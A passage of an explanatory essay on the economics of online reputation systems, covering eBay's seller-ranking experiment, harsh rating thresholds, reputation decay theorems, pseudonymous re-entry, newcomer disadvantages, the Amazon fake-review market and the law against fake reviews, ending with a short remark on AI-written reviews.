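If buyers can't see which sellers are better, eBay can move the better ones up the page. From 14 December 2011 to 2 January 2012, it gave a random 10% of its American traffic a search ranking that favoured sellers with high effective scores, and gave the rest the usual ranking. Because eBay assigned browsers rather than people to the rankings, Nosko and Tadelis analysed only users who came from a single browser, so that nobody in the sample had seen both rankings.

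| | Usual ranking | Ranking with the new measure |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 11,486,810 | 1,258,455 |
| Average effective score in search results, weighted by position | 60.13% | 61.85% |
| Average effective score of sellers that users bought from | 61.57% | 62.27% |
| Users who bought again within 180 days | 61.55% | 61.85% |

The return rate rose by 0.3 percentage points, but by only 0.1 points after Nosko and Tadelis adjusted for small differences in how much the two groups had used eBay before. That is about 1,300 extra returning buyers in a group of 1.26 million. The effects are tiny, but so was the treatment. eBay's other priorities limited how much weight the new measure could have, and the average seller that users bought from improved by less than a point. Among people who bought something during the experiment, the estimates imply that buying from a seller with an effective score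 ten points higher would raise the chance that a buyer comes back by about 2.5 points, with a confidence interval of roughly 0.5 to 4.4.

The ranking helped newcomers most, as the learning explanation predicts. Users with four or fewer past purchases returned about 0.25 points more often, while the effect on those with 60 or more was indistinguishable from zero. The ranking did not reduce eBay's sales in the short run. Users were just as likely to buy, though from somewhat different sellers.

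But the experiment measured whether buyers came back, not whether sellers tried harder. Because it lasted under three weeks, covered a tenth of the traffic and was unknown to users, sellers had no reason to answer messages faster or pack parcels better. All of the gain came from steering buyers towards sellers who were already good, which addresses adverse selection.

A permanent ranking of this kind could also raise effort, as reserved places do in Smit and Santos's model, because better sellers would get more jobs even if buyers ignored ratings. But the shift in sales has to be large enough to justify the effort, and sellers have to notice it. A seller in Tadelis's example needs 1.5 times as many sales to make careful work worthwhile, and a ranking that improves the average purchase by 0.7 points probably shifts far fewer sales than that.

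If eBay's ranking counted buyers' silence against sellers, telling sellers so would give them a stronger incentive to provide good service but make the measure less reliable. Nosko and Tadelis expect that sellers would harass silent buyers for positive feedback, so they recommend keeping the measure secret. Sellers would then have to learn from experience that better service brings more sales. eBay could instead use evidence that is harder for sellers to manipulate, such as the messages buyers send after a sale, though sellers would probably learn to influence those too.

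### When one bad rating is enough

Providers often fear bad ratings even though their average scores hardly differ. In *Lake Wobegon and the Panopticon*, Slee notes that nearly everyone has an excellent score, yet Uber drivers worry about a single bad rating because the company may drop them if their average falls below 4.6.

The more ratings a driver has, the less each one matters. One lapse barely changes an average over 500 trips. But if Uber applied its minimum average rating from the first trip, a driver with eight five-star ratings would have much to fear from one unreasonable passenger, because a one-star rating would lower the driver's average to 4.56.

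In Dellarocas's model, when fewer unhappy buyers report, each bad rating has to cost the provider more to deter skimping. Careful providers then lose more too if some users complain regardless of the service. Suppose a provider saves $10 by skimping on a job, and 1% of users always complain. If half of badly served users complain, a bad rating has to cost $20, and a careful provider loses an average of 20 cents a job. If only one in twenty complains, a bad rating has to cost $200, and the careful provider loses $2 a job. Removing providers whose ratings fall below a threshold can impose a penalty that large, but the penalty also falls on careful providers.

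Harsh penalties may also make complaints even rarer. Employers on the labour market became more generous as soon as their private answers could affect a worker's prospects, and a passenger who knows that a driver may lose the job over a one-star rating has a stronger reason to give five. The immediate change in the labour market was small, so a tougher threshold would probably still strengthen providers' incentive at first. Over several years, the gradual rise in ratings could undo much of that gain.

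Slee worries about the kind of effort such a threat produces. In his simulation, some customers treat the service as a relationship and say nothing after a bad experience, while others are demanding and always report one. A provider's best protection is to indulge the demanding customers, so ratings reward servility more than competence. Slee partly builds this result in by giving competence less weight the more often customer and provider interact. Still, a driver who can lose the job over one complaint has good reason to put effort into preventing complaints, whether or not that makes the ride safer.

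Compressed ratings offer little reward for improving beyond adequate service. In Decker's model of Airbnb, every listing of at least adequate quality gets five stars, so a host who has reached that level cannot raise the displayed score by improving further. Newcomers may gain little too. *Interface Design to Mitigate Inflation in Recommender Systems* (2023) cites a quasi-experiment on a restaurant platform in which inflated ratings led diners to try fewer new places and concentrated sales on the popular ones. Any reward for moving from adequate to excellent then has to come from written reviews, badges, or a ranking that uses information the stars no longer carry.

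## Does high effort last once a provider, or a whole market, has a good record?

The same bad rating costs a new provider far more than an established one. Suppose guests believe that a host is either conscientious, and cleans properly every time, or careless, and never does. Proper cleaning still earns a bad rating 10% of the time, because some guests are hard to please, and careless cleaning earns one 30% of the time. A bad rating is then three times as likely to come from a careless host, so it divides the odds that the host is conscientious by three. A good rating multiplies those odds by 9/7. If guests start out undecided and would pay $20 a night more for a host they knew to be conscientious, one bad rating has these effects:

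| Host's record so far | Guests' belief that the host is conscientious | Belief after one bad rating | Fall in price |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ratings | 50% | 25% | $5.00 |
| 10 good ratings | 92.5% | 80.5% | $2.41 |
| 20 good ratings | 99.3% | 98.1% | $0.26 |
| 30 good ratings | 99.9% | 99.8% | $0.02 |

A host with thirty good ratings can put in less effort and still benefit from past work, because guests have already formed a firm opinion of the host and one more rating hardly changes it. Averaging is not the cause, since these guests take full account of every rating.

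### First complaints and last sales on eBay

Cabral and Hortaçsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, reconstructed eBay sellers' histories from their feedback pages. They counted each piece of feedback as a sale, because eBay kept ratings permanently but sales records for only a month. On average, a seller's weekly sales were growing by 5% before the first negative rating and shrinking by 8% after it. Later negative ratings did much less harm than the first and arrived 25% faster.

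Cabral and Hortaçsu's 2006 draft, which has slightly different headline figures, gives more detail on 819 sellers of laptops, coins and Beanie Baby toys. The 311 sellers with repeated negatives received their first after an average of 241 rated sales and their second after another 189. Over their whole careers, these sellers received one negative for every 162 rated sales. Laptop sellers received their first negative after 93 sales and their second after only 59 more.

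Faster complaints could mean that sellers tried less hard or that buyers became more willing to complain. The draft tests two versions of the second explanation. Sellers were no more likely to retaliate against a first negative than against later ones, so fear of retaliation did not discourage first complaints more than later ones. Buyers who left the second or third negative were also not clearly harsher critics in general than those who left the first. Reduced effort is therefore the more plausible explanation, though no one observed sellers' effort directly.

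Worsening service does not seem to explain the fall in sales. A few buyers pressed the wrong button and left a negative rating beside a comment such as "Good transaction". In 41 cases where a seller's first negative was such a mistake, weekly sales growth still fell from about 14% to −12%. It is unclear from the draft whether buyers bid less or sellers, expecting fewer bids, listed fewer items. Sellers' reactions may explain part of the fall, because in the postcard experiment by Resnick and colleagues, where the seller kept listing as before, one or two negatives had no detectable effect on what buyers paid.

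These sellers seem to have relaxed after losing a perfect record, whereas the imaginary host relaxes after building a good one. The two patterns are compatible. Even a careful host gets a bad rating one time in ten, so guests learn little from a single bad rating. The median eBay seller had one negative in a career of about 400 ratings, so a first negative was much more surprising. Cabral and Hortaçsu explain their results with a model in which a seller works hard to protect a perfect record and gains far less from effort once that record is lost.

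Sellers with worse records were more likely to leave eBay, and departing sellers received a higher rate of negative feedback just before leaving than their lifetime average. Some may have planned to leave and stopped making an effort. Others may have run into trouble, served buyers badly and given up as a result. The pattern fits both explanations, but the incentive to skimp before a planned exit is easy to calculate.

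In Dellarocas's example, a seller who means to stay saves $10 by skimping and can expect to lose $10 on later sales. A seller who plans to stop after thirty more sales would lose only about $6.50, and one with five sales left would lose $1.60, because the bad rating has less time to lower prices. That calculation assumes that buyers don't know the seller plans to stop. In the laboratory market of Bolton and colleagues, where everyone knew which round was the last, trade collapsed shortly before the end.

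### Why a reputation wears out

Even a provider with no plans to leave may slowly lose its reputation. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003) prove in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* that some reputations cannot last forever, however patient the provider is.

Their main example fits a seller who deals with a new buyer each time. If the buyer is trusting, the seller earns 2 from careful work and 3 from skimping. If the buyer is wary, careful work earns 0 and skimping earns 1. Skimping therefore always earns the seller 1 more than careful work. A buyer wants to trust only if careful work is more likely than not. If the seller and buyer met only once, the seller would skimp and the buyer would be wary.

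Buyers think the seller may be a committed type that always works carefully. An ordinary seller, who cares only about profit, can exploit that uncertainty by behaving like the committed type. Buyers see public ratings but not effort, and any rating can follow either careful work or skimping. Over many sales, though, careful work and skimping produce different proportions of good ratings.

The theorem says that, if the seller is in fact ordinary, the probability that buyers assign to the committed type eventually falls to zero. The proof works by contradiction:

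1. Suppose that buyers go on for ever believing that an ordinary seller may be committed.
2. By then they have seen an enormous number of ratings. They can still be unsure only if the ordinary seller's ratings look just like a committed seller's, which requires the ordinary seller to work just as carefully.
3. Buyers therefore expect careful work from either type, and they trust the seller whatever the latest rating.
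4. The seller has seen the same ratings and can work out that buyers will go on trusting, so a single lapse costs almost nothing.
5. The seller therefore skimps. This contradicts the second step, because the ratings of the two types now differ and buyers will eventually notice.

Each lapse does almost no damage to a seller's reputation, but many lapses together reveal the seller's type. The table of hosts showed only part of this process because it assumed that an ordinary host never cleans. If ordinary hosts clean well while they build a record, guests learn less from good ratings and discover a host's type only after the host starts to coast.

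The theorem does not cover a reputation for conduct that the seller would choose anyway. It also assumes that ratings are noisy. If buyers could see every lapse for certain, the first lapse would expose the seller, and fear of exposure could sustain a reputation indefinitely. Clear evidence of what the seller did, such as parcel tracking, should therefore keep sellers careful for longer than buyers' opinions do.

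### What is left when the doubt has gone

A seller may keep making an effort even after losing the reputation. Cripps and colleagues show that play ends up in some equilibrium of the repeated game in which buyers know the seller's type, and in many of those equilibria buyers still reward good ratings. If careful work earns a good rating 90% of the time and skimping 30%, a patient seller could still average up to about 1.83 per sale, compared with 2 under full trust. But under a further technical condition, Cripps and colleagues also construct an equilibrium that very probably ends with the seller always skimping and buyers always wary.

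The theorem also doesn't establish when a reputation wears out, and a freelancer may well retire before it does. An earlier result, published in 1992 by the economists Drew Fudenberg and David Levine, shows that a patient enough seller earns nearly 2 per sale in every equilibrium, averaged from the start of the game with less weight on later sales. In the example, every equilibrium begins with a long stretch of almost complete effort and trust. The two results are consistent because a very patient seller can keep this stretch going until the remaining sales add little to the average.

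Cripps and colleagues argue that the long run is worth studying because an outsider often can't tell how old a relationship is. A buyer who arrives late may also get worse service than one who arrived early, even if the seller is the same and just as patient.

### Keeping buyers unsure

Buyers in the theorem see every past rating, so they eventually learn what kind of seller they face. *Sustainable reputations with rating systems* (Ekmekci, 2011) models a platform that collects all the ratings but shows buyers only one of a limited number of grades. Some such system has an equilibrium in which the seller can expect almost the full value of a good reputation after any history, however long. Because the grades leave out some of the evidence, buyers stay unsure about the seller, and a lower grade can still reduce the seller's profits.

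This result shows only that a suitable system exists and has one good equilibrium, not that every badge works. It also requires buyers to be unsure at the start whether the seller is ordinary. If they were certain of it, hiding ratings could not improve on the best result with full information. Ekmekci also finds grading systems that make nearly all buyers better off and the seller worse off, so a platform has to decide whose interests its grades should serve.

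A platform can also emphasize recent ratings. According to Pei, the Chinese shopping site TMall prominently displays a store's ratings from only the last two weeks. His work on short memories gives a reason why buyers might prefer short records. It also shows that a patient seller can get almost the full value of a good reputation even if buyers see only one past sale.

His example is a seller who makes goods to order, such as printed shirts. Customising an order costs more than sending standard stock, and the cost rises further if the buyer returns part of it, because other buyers pay less for customised goods. A seller willing to customise for wary buyers, when it costs most, would also have customised for trusting buyers, when it costs less. The seller therefore never gains by running down a good record and rebuilding it later. Because a seller can abandon a clean record only once, buyers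 who see a clean record can be nearly sure that it will continue.

Pei only partly answers Cripps and colleagues. Buyers in his model see without error how often the seller skimped, while the theorem of Cripps and colleagues depends on such errors. Even when buyers' memory is short enough that they get good service in every equilibrium, his result doesn't rule out lapses in the distant future, which hardly affect the seller's total profit.

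Changes in the provider can also keep buyers unsure. Flats get new managers and restaurants get new cooks, often without the profile showing it. Cripps and colleagues recommend models in which the provider's type changes at random, so that buyers never become certain of it.

Suppose that after each booking there is a 2% chance that a flat passes to a new manager, who is as likely to be conscientious as careless. However many good ratings the flat collects, guests' confidence that its manager is conscientious never rises above about 95.7%. One bad rating then cuts that confidence to 87.3% and the price by $1.68. With a permanent owner and thirty good ratings, a bad rating cut the price by 2 cents. Because the manager might have changed, every rating stays informative, which gives a good manager a reason to keep cleaning.

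Ekmekci, Gossner and Wilson (2012), in *Impermanent types and permanent reputations*, show that occasional, unseen replacement of providers can preserve nearly the full value of a reputation for a patient provider at any point in a career. But in Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo's low-quality market, changes in sellers' quality cause permanent records to end trade, even if buyers know every seller's quality at the start. Every good seller eventually turns bad for a time, gets a negative rating and is shut out for ever.

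### When a good reputation calls for the wrong service

Besides giving providers too little reason to work, a reputation can give experts a reason to do the wrong work. Economists usually illustrate this with a car mechanic. A motorist can't tell whether the car needs a new engine or a cheap tune-up, and a dishonest mechanic always replaces the engine. An honest mechanic may then do a tune-up even when the car needs a new engine, to avoid looking dishonest. Motorists who foresee this stop coming, even though the mechanic would have preferred to do the right repair.

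Jeffrey Ely and Juuso Välimäki showed in a 2003 article that unlimited records can push experts towards one kind of service, and that the market may break down. Lorecchio and Monte (2023) build on that article in *Bad reputation with simple rating systems* and find that simple ratings with a limited memory do better than either a complete record or none. On platforms, the danger is greatest where users can judge the bill or the inconvenience more easily than the need for the work, as with plumbers, tutors or doctors. For example, a customer may give five stars to a plumber who patches a pipe that needs replacing, because the pipe has not yet burst.

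### When almost every seller is honest

A whole market can slip much as a single provider can. Buyers who expect nearly every seller to be honest have little reason to act on a bad rating, so a seller who cheats does well. Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin calculate where this process settles.

In their model, the platform labels each seller Good or Bad. An honest seller gets the Good label with probability t and a cheat with a smaller probability f. A buyer meets one seller at random, sees the label, and gains r from an honest sale or loses 1 to a cheat. Let x be the share of honest sellers. Among all sellers, honest ones with a Bad label make up x(1 − t) and cheats with a Bad label (1 − x)(1 − f). Buying from a seller labelled Bad is worthwhile on average if

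r × x(1 − t) > (1 − x)(1 − f)

and the two sides are equal when the honest share is

x = (1 − f) / [r(1 − t) + (1 − f)]

With r at 0.85, t at 0.9 and f at 0.2, this comes to about 90%.

| Honest sellers in the market | Chance that a seller labelled Bad is honest | Buyer's expected gain from a seller labelled Bad | Who earns more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 70% | +0.30 | Cheats |
| 85% | 41% | −0.23 | Honest sellers |

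When 95% of sellers are honest, buyers buy regardless of the label. Honest sellers earn 0.85 per buyer and cheats earn 1, before the platform's commission, so sellers start copying the cheats. When 85% are honest, buyers accept only the Good label. Honest sellers then make a sale nine times in ten and earn 0.77 per buyer on average, while cheats make a sale one time in five and earn 0.20. Sellers copy the honest ones until the honest share is back at 90%. A market with no cheats is unstable, because buyers would ignore labels and the first cheat would earn more than the honest sellers.

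The return to 90% depends on honest sellers earning more than cheats whenever buyers pay attention. If m is the commission on each sale, this requires t(r − m) to exceed f(1 − m). Commission makes the condition harder to meet because it takes a larger share of an honest seller's profit than of a cheat's. With m at 0.72, a value Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin use, honest sellers survive only if cheats get the Good label less than about 42% of the time. If fewer than about 21% of sellers are honest, buyers refuse even those labelled Good, and trade stops.

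Mislabelling honest sellers does more harm here than mislabelling cheats. If the platform never gave a cheat the Good label, the stable share of honest sellers would rise only from 90% to 92%. Halving the rate at which honest sellers get the Bad label, from 10% to 5%, would raise the share to 95%. Buyers forgive a Bad label because it might be a mistake, and cheats benefit from that forgiveness. The platform has some control over both error rates, though its commission gives it interests of its own.

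### Buyers who leave the checking to others

The buyers in Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin's model know the share of honest sellers and base their decisions on it. In Masuda and Nakamura (2012), *Coevolution of Trustful Buyers and Cooperative Sellers in the Trust Game*, buyers and sellers both adapt, and the more successful habits spread. Some buyers buy from everybody, some only from well-rated sellers, and some from nobody, while others prefer badly rated sellers. A seller's label depends on the latest rating. Some buyers rate truthfully, apart from occasional mistakes, and the rest try to give everybody a Good rating.

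The only stable outcome with trade is a mixture of buyers who trust everybody and buyers who read ratings. The table applies Masuda and Nakamura's equations with r set to 0.85 and one in ten ratings wrong.

| Buyers who rate truthfully | Sellers who are honest | Buyers who ignore ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 82% |
| 50% | 83% | 68% |
| 10% | 64% | 26% |

When everybody rates truthfully, fewer than one buyer in five needs to read the ratings, because a cheat gains only 0.15 more per sale than an honest seller and losing a small minority of buyers cancels that gain. More buyers have to read the ratings when few rate truthfully, because cheats then keep their Good labels for longer.

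Buyers who ignore ratings also give honest sellers a chance to recover from an undeserved Bad rating. A badly rated seller needs another sale to earn a better label, and buyers who read ratings won't buy from one. In the first row of the table, honest sellers have the Good label 88% of the time and cheats have it 8% of the time. Using these rates in Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin's formula gives 90% honest sellers again, because both markets settle where buying from a badly rated seller breaks even on average.

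Masuda and Nakamura's market can also settle into no trade, with all sellers cheating and buyers staying away, depending on where it starts. In their simulations, the market reached trade from more starting points when honest sales were more valuable and more buyers rated truthfully. They assume that rating takes no effort and that the share of truthful raters never changes. If rating takes effort, buyers have a reason to stop, and honest selling disappears when too few rate truthfully. Masuda and Nakamura suggest rewarding buyers who rate, or denying other buyers access to sellers' records.

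In both models, a buyer can only accept or refuse a single seller. A buyer who refuses a badly rated seller goes without, so it makes sense to take the risk when most sellers are honest. On Airbnb, a guest who skips a badly rated flat can book another from the same list, and so loses little by checking ratings even if 95% of hosts are good. Users' attention to ratings should therefore fade less on such platforms than on Uber, which offers one driver at a time. Prices could still weaken that attention on Airbnb, since a guest who expects most hosts to be good may accept a badly rated flat for a modest discount.

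## What happens when providers can start again under a new name or buy good ratings?

A bad rating reduces a provider's future income only while the provider keeps the same account. If opening a new account takes little more than an email address, a provider can put in little effort until its record is ruined, then abandon the account and return as a newcomer.

The postcard experiment by Resnick and colleagues gives a rough idea of what a fresh start costs. Buyers would pay 8.1% more when the dealer sold under his own name than under a name with no record, so a newcomer earned about 7.5% less per sale. If a seller's effort costs a third of the price, skimping on one sale saves as much as the newcomer's discount takes away over four or five sales. If the seller skimps on twenty sales before anyone notices, the discount would have to last for nearly ninety sales to cancel the savings, and it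 shrinks as the new record grows.

### Making newcomers pay their dues

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, worked out how much cooperation a community can sustain when changing names is free. In their model, many people are paired at random each round, and both choose at the same time whether to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gains 1. If only one cheats, the cheat gains 2 and the other loses 1. If both cheat, neither gains anything. After each round a fixed share of people leave for reasons of their own, and newcomers replace them. Everyone can see the true history of every name but not the person behind it, so a cheat with a new name looks exactly like a newcomer.

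If names are permanent, cooperation can be sustained by a mild rule under which players cheat anyone who broke the rule in the last round and cooperate with everybody else. This rule fails when new names are free, because a player can cheat, gain 1 and return under a new name that everybody treats well. In theory, a harsher rule works, in which a single act of cheating makes everybody cheat forever, but then one person pressing the wrong key ends all cooperation.

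Cooperation does survive if established members sometimes cheat newcomers, and newcomers put up with it. Suppose a tenth of the people leave after each round, and ignore mistakes:

1. Veterans in good standing cheat the newcomers they meet 58% of the time.
2. A newcomer meets a veteran nine times in ten, and so expects to lose about 0.05 in the first round.
3. A veteran expects to gain 1.06, which is 1 from ordinary cooperation and a little extra from newcomers.
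4. A cheat who changes names swaps the veteran's position for the newcomer's and loses 1.11, but only with the 90% chance of still being there next round. The expected loss is 1, exactly what cheating gained.

With these dues, the community loses about 5% of what full cooperation would yield, because each person loses about half the value of one good round over a stay that averages ten rounds. The loss grows with turnover, to about 11% if a fifth of the people leave each round.

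Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium does appreciably better. Whatever the rules, veterans must expect to earn enough more than newcomers that nobody gains by cheating and coming back under a new name. The least wasteful way to create that gap is for veterans to take something from newcomers. When a veteran cheats a newcomer, the newcomer ends up 2 worse off and the veteran 1 better off, which creates a gap of 3 while the community loses only 1. Starting newcomers on small, low-stakes deals with each other is more wasteful, because newcomers lose and nobody gains.

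The proof assumes that fewer than 30% of people leave each round and that the community is large enough that somebody makes a mistake in almost every round. In a small group, members could see that nobody had cheated in the previous round and welcome this round's newcomers without charging them.

The model also assumes that every act of cheating is recorded. If only half were, a cheat would need a new name only half as often, and the gap would have to be 2.22 instead of 1.11. Even if veterans always cheated newcomers, one round of dues could produce a gap of only 1.9, so the dues would have to last longer. Unrecorded cheating therefore hurts honest newcomers as well as helping cheats.

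Newcomers' dues are milder in real markets. Friedman and Resnick mention new eBay sellers who accept lower prices, and online trades of cards for the game *Magic*, in which the person without a reputation has to send their card first.

### Entry fees and one name per person

An entry fee for each new account can replace the dues, and it wastes nothing if the money goes back to the members. But people value money differently. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, taking part is worth about 10 units over an average stay, and some members are so rich that money matters to them only a hundredth as much as it does to the others. The fee has to exceed 100 units to stop the rich from cheating and re-entering, and a fee that high keeps everyone else out.

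Their preferred remedy is to limit each person to one certified name per community. An intermediary checks who the applicant is and certifies the name without seeing it, like signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside so that the signature copies onto the page. Members then distrust anyone without a certificate, and full cooperation returns even though nobody reveals their identity to other members. A platform that checks passports or bank details at sign-up gets much the same effect with less privacy, as long as banned providers can't use a relative's documents.

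### Starting with the worst record

Dellarocas extended his model of a seller with a public record to cover free name changes. If new sellers start with a clean record, a seller can drop the account after the first negative rating and open another. A negative rating then does the seller no harm, so the seller never makes an effort and buyers expect none, even if the profit margin is larger.

The remedy in the model is to start every new seller with the worst possible record, so that nobody gains by starting again. If the platform shows the last thirty ratings, a new seller begins with thirty negatives and has to replace them by earning better ones.

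In Dellarocas's running example, where careful work costs $10 a sale, each negative rating on the starting record reduces a seller's future income by $11.12. A seller who started with no negative ratings and could not change names would earn about $2,390 over the life of the business, in today's money.

| Ratings the platform shows | Cost to a new seller of starting with all negatives | Share of lifetime profit |
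|---|---|---|
| 1 | $11 | 0.5% |
| 10 | $111 | 5% |
| 30 | $334 | 14% |

The cost is smallest when the platform shows only the latest rating, because one good sale then clears the record. Dellarocas also proved that when name changes are free, no system that publishes a seller's full history can do better than one that shows only the latest rating. With permanent names, the length of the record made no difference to the best achievable result, so the short record's advantage comes from easy name changes. This result again assumes that buyers already know the seller's ability.

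Dellarocas suggested that eBay consider starting new members with a few negative ratings. Airbnb does nearly the opposite by giving new listings some help in search. That is safe only if Airbnb can recognise a host who returns under a new name. A flat is probably easier to recognise than a seller of phone cases, because its address and rooms stay the same when the account name changes.

### What honest newcomers pay

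Newcomers would struggle even if nobody changed names, because the first user to try one takes a risk and later users get most of the benefit. Pallais (2013), in *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets*, measured this on oDesk, the freelance marketplace that later became Upwork. Pallais advertised ten-hour data-entry jobs and hired 952 people at random from 3,767 applications asking for $3 an hour or less. Those who did the work got a public rating from one to five based on their speed, accuracy and punctuality. Half of the hired group could get only a bland comment with the rating, while the other half received a detailed one if they scored at least four.

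Among applicants who had never had a job on the site, 12% of those Pallais did not hire found work there in the next two months, and they earned an average of $10. Of those she hired and reviewed in the ordinary way, 30% found further work, and they earned an average of $27. The review seems to have made the difference. Employers could see at once that Pallais had hired these people, but could not see their ratings for another nine to eleven days. The hired workers were no more likely than the others to get work elsewhere during the week of the job, but they became more likely to once the ratings appeared.

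One more ordinary review did not significantly raise experienced freelancers' earnings, while detailed reviews raised their average earnings from $101 to $187. But among highly rated workers, revealing that someone had missed the deadline reduced their later earnings by about $35.

Each hire cost Pallais an average of $16.64 and raised the worker's earnings by about $20 over two months and $66 over six. An ordinary employer pays that cost but gets none of the gain, which goes to the worker and to later employers, so employers hire too few newcomers. Employment rose in the job categories that the experiment affected most, relative to the rest, which suggests that the hired workers had not simply taken jobs from others, though this comparison was not randomised.

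Newcomers could in principle compensate employers by charging less, but Ahmed, Tirmazee and Wu (2025), in *Beliefs, Reputation, and Barriers to Entry in Online Labor Markets*, report that few do. Their survey suggests that newcomers are unsure of their own ability and fear that employers will take a low wage as a sign of poor work.

Helping newcomers conflicts with deterring cheats who return under new names. If a platform paid for everybody's first job and review, it would remove part of the disadvantage of starting without a reputation, which discourages cheats from taking a new name. A platform can do both only if it can tell newcomers from returning providers.

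How long newcomers stay at a disadvantage depends on how quickly ratings separate good providers from bad. Hui, Klein and Stahl (2023) simulated this in *Learning from Online Ratings* with a model fitted to eBay data. They surveyed 1,000 American online shoppers, who on average put the chance of a good experience at 88% with a high-quality seller and 49% with a lower-quality one, and thought 69% of new sellers were high-quality. In the simulation, 25 sales, which produce about 17 ratings, are enough to classify a seller correctly 95% of the time.

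That is quick for a busy shop but slow for a host with two bookings a month. It is also optimistic, because the simulated buyers know which sales went unrated and interpret the missing ratings correctly, whereas eBay does not show buyers this information. The simulated sellers also have a fixed quality and keep their names. A poor seller who restarts every ten sales may never build a record long enough for buyers to notice the poor quality.

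Restarting under a new name hurts honest newcomers even when nobody deliberately penalizes them. Suppose 100 sellers join, 69 good and 31 poor, and each poor seller later opens three more accounts. Buyers then see 193 accounts that look new, and only 36% belong to good sellers. By the survey's figures, the chance of a good experience with a newcomer falls from 76% to 63%, so a sensible buyer pays newcomers less.

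### Buying a record

Providers can also buy good ratings instead of earning them. He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2021), in *The Market for Fake Reviews*, followed about 1,500 Amazon products whose sellers bought reviews in 2019 and 2020. The sellers recruited reviewers in private Facebook groups, of which about 23 were active on a typical day, with an average of 16,000 members each. A recruit searched for the product on Amazon, bought it, waited about ten days and posted a five-star review, preferably a long one with photographs. The seller then refunded the price through PayPal. For about 15% of products, the seller also paid the reviewer cash, averaging $6.24. Because the recruit had bought the product, Amazon marked the review as a verified purchase.

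Most of these products were neither new nor badly rated. They averaged 4.4 stars when the researchers first saw them in the groups, slightly more than competing products, and only 17 were in their first week on sale.

After the buying began, the number of new reviews per week roughly doubled, and the average of each week's ratings rose by about 0.11 stars. Estimated sales went from about 16 units a week to about 20. Many sellers also cut prices and advertised more, so He and colleagues isolated the effect of the reviews by using an unusually large deletion of reviews by Amazon in March 2020. The sellers of 74 products had started buying reviews at a time that exposed them to the deletions. These products gained few reviews overall, and their sales rank worsened by about 22%, while the rank of products whose sellers had started buying at other times improved by about 16%.

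Ratings fell back within two to four weeks, and sales dropped once the seller stopped recruiting reviewers. The share of one-star reviews then rose, especially for products that had been on Amazon for less than 60 days when the seller began buying reviews. Two months after the buying stopped, more than 20% of these products' new ratings were one-star.

The Amazon results count against some theorists' argument that fake reviews might be harmless. In theory, good sellers gain more from being discovered, so they might buy the most reviews, as they might buy the most advertising, and a good newcomer could use them to get past the problem that Pallais describes. But good products should have kept their ratings, and these products did not. Some angry buyers may have given one star to pull down a score they thought was inflated, but even they had expected something better.

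### When buying ratings is cheaper than effort

He and colleagues also calculated what a bought review costs. The seller gets most of the refunded price back as a sale, but loses the cost of making the product, Amazon's commission, the PayPal fee and sales tax. If λ is the share of the price left after production costs, and the commission is 8%, the number of extra genuine sales that pays for one bought review is

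(1.175 − λ) / (λ − 0.08)

They compare two products that both sell for $25. The better one costs $20 to make, and its seller needs about eight extra sales to pay for a bought review, while the seller of the poorer one, which costs $15 to make, needs only 2.4. Klein and Leffler argue that a wide margin keeps a seller honest because the seller has more to lose. Here a wide margin also lets the seller recover the cost of a fake review with fewer sales, and skimping on quality is one way to widen it.

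A bought review of the poorer product costs the seller about $19. To keep an average of 4.5, the seller needs seven five-star reviews for each genuine one-star review, at a total cost of about $136. Making the poorer product saves $5 a unit, so buying reviews costs less than making the better product if fewer than one sale in 27 leads to a one-star review. If one buyer in ten is badly disappointed and a quarter of those leave a one-star review, that is one sale in forty, and buying reviews costs less. If all the disappointed buyers left one, the seller would have to spend nearly $14 a sale on fake reviews to save $5.

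Deleting bought reviews also makes buying them less worthwhile. If Amazon removed 40% of them, the seller in the one-in-forty case would have to buy more, at a cost of about $5.65 per sale, and would be better off making the better product. Amazon eventually deleted about 43% of all reviews on the products in the study, and the deletions seem to have been well targeted. But half of them came more than 53 days after the review was posted, and the typical recruiting campaign the researchers saw lasted six days.

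Providers who buy ratings can also avoid some of the costs of being new. In the simulation by Hui, Klein and Stahl, 17 ratings reveal a seller's type. Buying that many would cost the seller of the poorer product about $330, so anyone who had saved more than that by skimping under an old name could afford to start again under a new one with a ready-made record.

Fake jobs can be even cheaper for services, because a host with an empty night spends almost nothing on a guest who never turns up. At the fee rates used for Amazon, λ would be close to 1, and one genuine booking would pay for about five fake ones.

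### The law on fake reviews

The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, adopted a rule against fake reviews in August 2024. It took effect that October (Gennaro 2025, *FTC Warns 10 Companies About Their Consumer Reviews*). The rule bans reviews that misrepresent the reviewer's experience, reviews by insiders and relatives who don't disclose their connection, rewards given only for positive reviews, and the suppression of negative reviews (Inside Privacy, *FTC Issues Warning Letters for Violations of Consumer Reviews Rule*). The refund-for-five-stars deal on Facebook clearly breaks the rule. Each violation can cost up to $53,088.

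In theory, that fine is a huge deterrent. If a bought review brings the seller of the poorer product five extra sales, it yields a profit of about $20, so a one-in-2,500 chance of paying the full fine would wipe out the gain. But the Commission's first public action under the rule, in December 2025, was only to send warning letters to ten companies. KJK's *FTC Consumer Review Rule Enforcement* (2026) says that the conduct at issue included paying employees to collect five-star reviews from friends and family, and that the letters are not findings of liability. The Commission may also have trouble reaching sellers, since 84% of the Amazon products that He and colleagues could match to a trademark record belonged to sellers in China.

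Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has banned fake reviews since April 2025 and requires sites that publish reviews to take reasonable steps to keep fakes out. These sites are easier to find than anonymous sellers, and they hold the data needed to spot fakes. The Competition and Markets Authority can fine a firm up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking these rules.

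### AI-written reviews and AI buyers

An AI model can write a plausible review for almost nothing. This saves sellers much more on sites where anyone can post without buying anything than on Amazon, where the main expense was a real purchase by a real account. AI writing may also make fakes harder to spot. In 2020 sellers paid for American reviewers partly because Amazon's filters were more likely to catch reviews by bots and by cheap foreign workers with limited English, and a language model does not make the same mistakes. The American rule depends on whether a review misrepresents somebody's experience, so it should apply to such reviews whether a person or an AI wrote them.

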